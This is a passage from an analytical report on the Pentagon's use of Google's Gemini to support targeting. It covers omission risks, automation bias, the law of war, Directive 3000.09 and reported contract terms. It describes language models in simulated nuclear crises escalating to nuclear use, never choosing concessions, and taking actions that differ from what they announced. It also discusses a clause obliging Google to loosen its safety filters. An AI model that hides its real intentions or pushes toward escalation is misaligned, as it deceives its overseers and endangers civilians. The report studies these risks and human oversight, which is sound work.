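The Pentagon could measure this. Its staff could assemble 100 files of 30 reports each and plant one report about civilians in every file. In half the files, the planted report would use a different name for the building than the other reports do. Staff would then count how many summaries mention the civilians. The test needs no secret material and would take a small team perhaps a week or two.

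Even a low omission rate could matter in a large campaign. Suppose one file in ten contains such a report and the model leaves it out 3 per cent of the time. At the Iran war's average pace of 342 targets a day, about one summary a day would omit such a report. The one-in-ten and 3 per cent rates are made up, and the true ones could be much higher or lower.

### Planning in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Gemini 3 Flash is apparently the same model that the Pentagon added to its unclassified portal on the day Google signed the classified amendment.

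On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change.

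The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation, and how often its action matched its announcement.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Action matched announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through simulated accidents | 72–75% |
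| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72–75% |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. One game is far too few to estimate how often it would do this, and Gemini made strategic nuclear threats less often than either of the other two models. There is more evidence that Gemini is unpredictable, because Payne measured how often its actions matched its announcements over many turns.

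Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest option the models chose was returning to the starting position, which they did about 7 per cent of the time.

If this carries over to ordinary mission planning, a model that drafts options for a commander might never suggest postponing a strike. But Payne's game may have encouraged aggression. Every game produced a winner, and one of the two states had a risk-taking leader, so the models may partly have been playing a role. An officer who asks for "three options, including one without force" gives the model a different task from the one in the game.

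Payne also measured how far off the models' predictions were on the game's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000 points. In games without a deadline, Gemini's forecasts were off by an average of 149 points, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 85 for Claude. In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but it predicted another threat anyway and was destroyed on that turn. A commander who read only the forecast would have missed that warning.

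Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, largely because it became much more willing to escalate. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may behave differently when a planner tells it that a decision is due in an hour.

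*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examined a task closer to targeting, in which language models chose sites to strike in simulated conflicts. It concludes that models pose a significant risk of suggesting strikes that the law of war forbids. Every model, in every region, also chose targets used by both civilians and the military, some of which an army may lawfully attack. Which model was used predicted the risk better than any other factor, and differences between regions were rarely significant. Good behaviour by Claude or Grok would therefore be weak evidence about Gemini.

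All these simulations gave models more independence than any official has described for Gemini. A person reviewing the model's draft could strike out an unlawful target or ask why no option involves waiting, though how much protection this gives depends on the reviewer.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a school as a target because software recommended it. It can also lead them to fail to act because the software didn't flag a problem, as when a lawyer doesn't ask about civilians because the summary doesn't mention any.

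Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it, algorithm aversion, and it can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. It would therefore be a poor rule to tell reviewers simply to distrust the computer.

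Reviewers may find it harder to tell right advice from wrong as models improve. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 50 good summaries in a row comes to expect the next one to be good too. Kahn and colleagues add that current AI tends to produce plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures, so a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully is unlikely to notice them.

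### Two experiments with aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times without time pressure and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

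In ten further rounds, participants saw each picture for 10 or 7 seconds, with some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. After they answered, they usually received a recommendation from an adviser and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether to describe the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether to call it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

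Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This shows how readily they followed advice, not how often they erred, because switching to correct advice is sensible. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding, while experts have learned where the technology fails.

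The participants did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so trained analysts might behave quite differently.

Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Because the study included so few cadets, their true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 12 per cent.

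The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. A commander would want officers to behave as the cadets did, provided that the description is true.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of the easy rounds with an AI adviser. The advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so about nine in ten rounds with right advice were counted as rejections. This is probably a misleading measure of distrust, because participants counted as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who started with the right answer and sensibly kept it therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

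The cadets' 92 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of a model's errors military reviewers catch. The cadets were looking at aircraft shapes with a guide to compare them against, and no similar guide exists for checking whether a warehouse holds missiles. They were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, whereas an officer on shift may be tired and checking a fortieth target. Neither experiment used text written by a language model, which can include persuasive reasons for a wrong conclusion.

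The participants also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a target folder usually sees the conclusion first, and may never form an independent view. For this reason alone, I expect real reviewers to accept more wrong advice than the cadets did.

 

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Crews supervise the American army's Patriot air defence system, which is highly automated. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft within about two weeks. They killed Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

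The Tornado was returning to base from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore had reason to think it was heading for them, and fired under their rules for self-defence. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article for Australian soldiers, stresses that several problems combined to cause the shooting. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, published a study by the army psychologist John Hawley and likewise described both shootings as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

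One of the human failures began with the system's design. Its developers had automated everything they could and left the crew to monitor the software and override it when it was wrong. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* argues that people do this job badly, and that Patriot crews already relied too much on the automation before they fired their first missile of the war. Horowitz and Kahn add that army practice favoured the automatic settings. A crew member who accepted the computer's classification was therefore doing roughly what the army had taught.

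The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board task force, which counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights. At a hypothetical error rate of one flight in 1,000, the software would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack.

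The comparison is limited because a Patriot crew had seconds, while planners who use Gemini to study a building normally have hours or days. But the rarity of real targets causes the same difficulty however much time people have.

### When real targets are rare

This example uses invented numbers that don't describe Gemini or any military system. A model examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, of which 200 are military and 9,800 are civilian. It flags as military 90 per cent of the military objects (180) and 5 per cent of the civilian ones (490). Although the model is right about 95 per cent of the civilian objects, 73 per cent of its flags are wrong because civilian objects far outnumber military ones.

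Reviewers then check all 670 flags. They reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the right ones. They approve 162 military objects and 98 civilian ones, so 38 per cent of the approvals are errors. The reviewers may still feel that the system works, because they have caught 392 mistakes.

The table changes only the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject.

| Wrong flags rejected | Military objects approved | Civilian objects approved | Share of approvals that are errors |
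|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 162 | 245 | 60% |
| 80% | 162 | 98 | 38% |
| 90% | 162 | 49 | 23% |
| 95% | 162 | About 25 | 13% |
| 99% | 162 | About 5 | 3% |

Reviewers would have to reject more than 96 per cent of the wrong flags to get the share of errors below 10 per cent. The cadets' 8 per cent error rate wouldn't be quite low enough, even if they could repeat it in war.

The share of military objects matters just as much. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, just under 5 per cent of the entries on the list produced by the same model and reviewers would be wrong. A model that does very well when analysts test it on images of enemy bases could therefore do very badly in a city.

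Improving the model reduces errors, but possibly by less than its developers expect. If it flagged 1 per cent of civilian objects instead of 5, and reviewers stayed as alert as before, the share of errors would fall from 38 to 11 per cent. If reviewers became less alert because the model had improved, and rejected only half of its wrong flags, the share would fall only to 23 per cent.

The example generously assumes that all wrong flags are equally easy to catch. In practice, reviewers will quickly reject a bus the model called a missile launcher, but many will miss the error when the model flags a school as a barracks and military records still list it as one, because every document they consult matches the model's output.

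### Which remedies work?

Some evidence suggests that training helps people resist wrong advice. The cadets, who take courses on AI and on decisions in war, resisted it better than civilians did. But they also scored higher in the practice rounds (77 per cent, compared with 52 per cent) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge of AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may come from military training in general or from the kind of person who goes to West Point, and the researchers say they can't prove that training caused it.

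A short course might even backfire. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The experiment didn't follow anyone through a course, so the pattern may not apply to training, but it is still a reason to test how the Pentagon's hour-long sessions affect judgement before relying on them. Because training happens in advance, it takes almost no time during an operation.

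Showing an answer's sources helps only if reviewers use them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Citations under a summary could easily have this effect, because they look like proof that somebody has checked it. Opening the cited reports also takes time, about an hour for 30 reports at two minutes each.

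Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the model's. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither tested the reverse, so they don't measure how much it helps. For a target file, the reviewer would have to study the evidence without the model's summary, which would use up most of the time the model had saved. A command might therefore use this method only for buildings in populated areas.

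In theory, a second reviewer would remove most of the mistaken approvals. In the invented example, suppose a second person checks the 260 approvals and is just as accurate as the first. The list shrinks to 146 military objects and about 20 civilian ones, so the civilian share falls from 38 to 12 per cent. At half an hour per object, the first review takes 335 hours and the second adds 130, or 39 per cent more work. The second reviewer also wrongly rejects another 16 real targets.

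That calculation holds only if the two people make mistakes independently. If both read the same summary, the second might catch only 20 per cent of the wrong flags that the first missed, which would leave the share of errors at 35 per cent for the same extra work. Using another model as the second reviewer would be much faster, but models often fail for the same reason. It would be better to give the second person different evidence, such as recent images or local maps.

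More time probably helps reviewers, though the aircraft experiments don't isolate its effect. Participants were more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features. Reviewing 670 flags takes about 22 hours at two minutes each and 335 hours at half an hour each. More time also helps little if the reviewer has no new evidence.

Rules and software design matter too. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis system and concludes that differences in training, procedures and policies can lead organisations to use the same tools in very different ways. CSET also recommends keeping designs consistent and telling existing users clearly about any change, since people who learned an earlier version may misread a new one. This advice could slow down updates, and it applies directly to Maven, whose developers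 made dozens of changes after the Minab strike. But organisational culture doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The Vincennes, which mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship.

A command could also hide known mistakes among the model's flags and count how many the reviewers reject. This would give reviewers a reason to stay alert when the software is usually right, and it would replace the invented 80 per cent with a measured figure. Planting ten errors among 670 flags would increase the work by about 1.5 per cent. The software would have to remove every planted error before the list reached anyone who could order a strike.

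## What do law and military policy require of the people who decide?

American commanders must check that a target is military, weigh the harm they expect to civilians and take whatever precautions are feasible. These duties still apply when a language model wrote the target file. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover a model that only gives advice, so the policy wouldn't require anyone to test such a model before officers rely on it.

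### What "lawful" permits

The phrase "any lawful government purpose" permits whatever the law doesn't forbid. For the US military, that law consists of the Constitution, acts of Congress, and the treaties and customs of war that bind the United States. The Pentagon's own policies are weaker limits. A soldier who ignores a directive may be disobeying an order, but the department's leaders can rewrite most directives without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon could therefore allow a use of Gemini that its policy now forbids, with no change to Google's contract.

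Few statutes deal with military AI. American policy doesn't prohibit the military from developing or using autonomous weapons, despite a number of news reports to the contrary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a primer updated in March. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited the primer when she wrote to Hegseth that no law stops the department from using such weapons in war. If Congress hasn't forbidden weapons that pick their own targets, it is unlikely to have forbidden software that suggests targets to an officer. For targeting, then, "lawful" mainly means permitted by the law of war.

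### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The fullest statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. American governments dispute some of the details but accept the basic duties as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The imaginary warehouse from the targeting example would qualify if it held missiles, even with 40 families asleep inside, so distinction alone wouldn't protect them.

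The rule of proportionality might forbid the attack, because it bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Forty families could be about 160 people, and the commander would have to judge whether destroying a store of missiles justified that many deaths. The law has no formula for this judgment but requires the commander to make it, and nobody can do that properly if the file puts the expected deaths near zero.

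Precaution requires people to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. An analyst can spend an hour reading all 30 reports about the warehouse if the strike is planned for tomorrow night, but not if the target is a missile lorry that may drive off in ten minutes.

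This duty concerns how the commander came to believe the facts, so it matters most when a model has summarised the evidence. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also instructed commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That presumption helps little if the summary includes only evidence against protected status.

### Who is responsible when software prepared the facts?

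The protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That includes the planners and the commander, but not the software or, ordinarily, the company that sold it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander "remains accountable" and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. The Pentagon agrees on this point.

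Deciding what a responsible person should have known is harder. Courts judge commanders by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. The best-known case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were close behind. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him.

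The commander who approved the warehouse could make a similar defence, since the brief mentioned no civilians. A prosecutor would reply that the aid worker's report was in the command's files. No court seems to have decided whether a fact is "available" to a commander when it is in the file but missing from a model's summary. The answer might depend largely on whether the commander knew that such summaries leave things out. That gives commands a reason not to measure their models' omissions, because doing so would make it harder to plead ignorance. But a court could reasonably treat the failure to measure them as a fault in itself.

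An attack can be unlawful even if the commander isn't guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and some courts also accept recklessness, so an honest mistake is seldom a crime. But the country may still have broken its duty to verify the target. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the Minab school strike a war crime, so it evidently didn't regard outdated records as a complete excuse.

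### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The newer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator is able to stop it.

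A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank is too general to count as selecting a target. A drone that patrols for an hour and attacks any vehicle of a certain type is therefore autonomous, even though its crew chose the type.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon can meet this design rule even if nobody then exercises that judgement. A separate rule requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Neither rule sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of evidence.

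The wording is deliberately vague. The primer quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and a rule strict enough for the warehouse could get them killed. Still, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the phrase when it replaced the directive. An officer can't tell from the text whether one minute per target is too little.

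#### The review procedure

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

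The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows human judgement and that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers also need a completed legal review and results from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat the system.

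Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do some non-lethal systems, or supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Under a statute reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the defense secretary must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration.

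The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems "that are not weapon systems". It also doesn't bind other agencies. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has been actively involved in armed drone operations abroad.

### Is a chatbot that ranks targets a weapon?

Gemini is probably not a weapon system if it only advises. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, staff and services they need to operate. A window in which Gemini ranks 40 buildings contains no weapon. But someone could argue that the Maven Smart System is part of that equipment, because users can order strikes from it.

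Even if that argument succeeded, the directive would still let software in a semi-autonomous weapon identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank selected targets, as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select. The table applies the 2023 definitions to a few arrangements.

| Arrangement | Likely category | What the directive demands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini ranks 40 buildings in software that has no link to a weapon, and an officer chooses | Not a weapon system | Nothing |
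| The software sends the officer's choice to an armed drone, which attacks only that building | Arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Realistic testing, trained operators and a clear interface, but no senior review |
| The software sends its top-ranked building to the drone, and the officer can only call off the attack | Autonomous weapon | All of that, plus senior review before development and before fielding |

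The Pentagon doesn't appear to have said publicly which row Maven belongs in. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the software that connects finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS writes that this would require a new definition, which implies that the current one doesn't cover this software.

The only difference between the second and third rows is an officer's choice. An officer who accepts every recommendation within two seconds still "selects" the targets. Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to address this with a "five-second rule". The group argues that a person without at least a few seconds to process the information can become a rubber stamp.

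A five-second minimum would be a very weak requirement for planned strikes. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name would have spent four times the minimum, and the commander who gave the warehouse one minute would have spent 12 times. Nobody can open and read an intelligence report in five seconds. The rule makes more sense for weapons that defend against missiles, where a longer minimum could be dangerous.

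Even if the directive doesn't apply, the law of war, the rules of engagement, the targeting manual and the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles of 2020 still do. One of those principles calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. This is hard to apply to a model the department may use for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon could comply by defining each use separately, for example "summarising reports on a building for a target folder", and testing the model on it. It has published no such test for Gemini.

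### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Congress may know more, because the defense secretary must report any change to the defense committees within 30 days.

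Trump's memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter review. But it also requires them to assure that every AI technology they adopt, not just weapons, is reliable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by, among other things, targeting recommendations. If the Pentagon answers his question in the directive itself, the directive could cover advice for the first time.

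Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". The framework that accompanied the memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect noncombatants, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimate. It was one of the few American rules on using AI advice about a strike, and it would have applied directly to the warehouse. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, also within 90 days, and either could contain a similar rule.

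### Competing phrases for human control

Governments and campaigners use several phrases for the role a person should play, and someone reviewing a model's target file would have to do quite different things depending on which phrase applied.

"Human in the loop" is the loosest term in practice. The Congressional Research Service applies it to semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator selects the target. It contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who can watch and stop the weapon, and a human "out of the loop", who can do neither once the weapon is active. The term describes a person's role in the process but not what that person knows, so it covers the commander who approved the warehouse.

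"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase from 2013, and many governments and campaigners have since adopted it. It also appears in British defence doctrine, according to The Cove. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require the person to understand the system, have enough information and time to decide, and be able to refuse. Someone reviewing the warehouse file would need to know that a model wrote the description and what such models tend to miss, and would need time to open the reports, so the commander's one minute would not meet this standard.

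The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which CNAS (2023) called a centrepiece of the US government's position at the UN. NATO's principles for military AI contain a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In a note on the dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that the requirement for human judgement does not mean a human must be in the loop when a weapon operates. A person can exercise that judgement earlier, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a commander could exercise judgement by approving Maven's method for ranking missile sites in the morning, then spend very little time on each site in the afternoon. The commander's superiors decide whether this is "appropriate", which depends on the context.

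Several countries want binding language that combines the last two ideas, and at UN talks in March they pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Google's public commitment to "appropriate human oversight" matches the wording of another British military policy and is about as flexible as the American phrase.

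The old duty of precaution gives a clearer answer in the warehouse case than any of these phrases. Somebody should have read the reports, because they were in the building and the staff had a day to do it.

### The AI strategy and the policy on civilian harm

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January, is mainly about speed. It calls for the department to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. One of its leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Google agreed to such terms three months later.

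Instruction 3000.17, the Pentagon's December 2023 policy on civilian harm, fits a language model better than Directive 3000.09 does because it applies to military operations whatever tools the staff use. It requires commands to consider the civilians around a target when planning, to assess reports that they have harmed civilians, and to respond to harm they caused. A specialist who follows it would ask who lives near the warehouse, without first having to settle whether Gemini is a weapon.

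The instruction depends on such specialists. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the office that ran the policy, as well as its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised commands. Congress had established the centre by law in 2022, so the department couldn't legally abolish it alone, but it could remove staff. Bloomberg linked staff cuts to the lack of any specialist review before the Minab strike. Warren still cited the instruction in July 2026 as part of the department's obligations, so it was apparently still formally in effect.

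The Pentagon's operational test office, which helps check whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, also faces cuts. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds.

### Bills in Congress and the UN talks

In April, Axios described Congress as far from passing any safeguards on military AI. Proposals moved faster in the summer, when both armed services committees drafted the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual legislation that sets military policy.

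The Senate committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that relevant systems let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

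Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, a requirement that would be particularly useful for language models. After a strike on the warehouse, investigators could see which reports the model had retrieved and whether the aid worker's was among them. Liang describes the framework as applying to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it may cover some advisory software, depending on how Congress defines the systems.

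The Senate committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of military AI, and its Republican majority accepted draft text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Liang called the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

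Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats wrote most of this year's proposals, so similar bills should get further in the new Congress, though President Trump could veto them.

In November, countries at the UN review conference on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks concern autonomous weapons (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026), so even a binding treaty with that scope would not cover a model that drafts a target list for an officer.

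### Is existing law enough?

The American government argues that the law of war doesn't need a new rule each time the tool changes, because it already applies to a commander who relies on a spreadsheet, a scout or a language model. Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum, summarised it as placing accountability in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. American officials also say that automation could protect civilians. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the primer, argued that automating the identification and selection of targets could make strikes more accurate.

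Critics reply that many of the safeguards were written for weapons, not advice. Before the Pentagon buys or modifies a weapon, lawyers review whether it is lawful and testers check whether it works. A model that describes a warehouse can affect who dies as much as the bomb's guidance system does, but Directive 3000.09 requires neither check if the model isn't part of a weapon. Warren objected more broadly, writing that a standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to civilian harm.

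The government is right that existing law already sets out whom a military may attack and who is accountable for it. A separate law of war for chatbots would probably add little. But the existing duties apply to one attack at a time, and outsiders usually examine compliance only after people have died, if the files ever become public. These duties are therefore a poor way to discover that a model leaves out one civilian report in 30 across thousands of folders.

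Testing and record-keeping could reveal problems before a strike. Congress or the Pentagon could extend the directive's testing rules to any software whose output goes into a target folder, even if the software isn't part of a weapon. This wouldn't require agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. It would take time and money, though, and a badly designed rule could delay software that helps staff find civilians.

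## Does the contract limit how Gemini is used, and who could check?

The contract seems to add few limits on Gemini's military use beyond existing law. Under the reported terms, Gemini "should not be used for" certain purposes, but Google can't veto lawful operations and must help adjust the model's safety filters on request. Google probably can't see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network, so checking falls mainly to government inspectors and Congress.

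Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. The quoted clauses come from The Information, which relied on a single anonymous source, according to Slashdot. The lawyers who commented on the clauses were therefore reading excerpts, and a definition or enforcement section elsewhere in the contract could change what the clauses mean.

### The three reported clauses

In the first clause, as The Jerusalem Post quoted it, the parties agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, with target selection added in brackets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally create a duty with "shall not" or "will not", while "should not" usually expresses advice and "not intended for" describes a purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*,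 reported experts' view that the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google's lawyers could still point to the words "the parties agree", and a judge with the whole document might give those words some weight, but the case would be hard to win.

The clause is also ambiguous about whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or to surveillance too. If it applies to both, Google accepted mass surveillance of Americans as long as it is appropriately supervised. The words in brackets could cover any use of Gemini to choose targets, or only target selection inside an autonomous weapon.

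On every reading, the clause permits target selection under "appropriate" oversight, which the reported text doesn't define. If Gemini picked five of 40 buildings and an officer approved them in a minute, the Pentagon could call that appropriate. The clause doesn't mention target identification or targeting support, so a summary that left the sheltering families out of the warehouse file would not violate it.

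Under the second clause, which is the clearest, the agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In theory Google could still object to an unlawful operation, but it would have to find out about the operation and then persuade the government's lawyers that they were wrong. Google and the government might disagree widely about what is lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the Pentagon called its strikes on boats off Venezuela legal, although most of the dead were probably fishermen. The strikes had killed 215 people by late June.

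The third clause requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Filters are programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. The military has good reasons to want them changed, since a filter designed for the public might refuse to summarise a report on roadside bombs. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that he reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. This is the only one of the three clauses that clearly requires anyone to do anything.

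#### What would follow a breach?

None of the reported text sets a penalty for breaking the terms. The law professor Jessica Tillipman writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier who thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money later. She adds that many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. Anthropic's 2025 award was of this kind, and Google's probably was too, since it came from the same round.

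Money would also be a poor remedy. If the Pentagon let Gemini choose targets without proper oversight, the people harmed would be those hit by the strikes, and Google would struggle to show a financial loss.

Google might have a right to end the contract, though nobody has reported one. Ending it would not undo earlier strikes. It also might not stop the military from using Gemini, because according to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic withdrew it before the military had a replacement.

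### OpenAI's terms and the ones Anthropic sought

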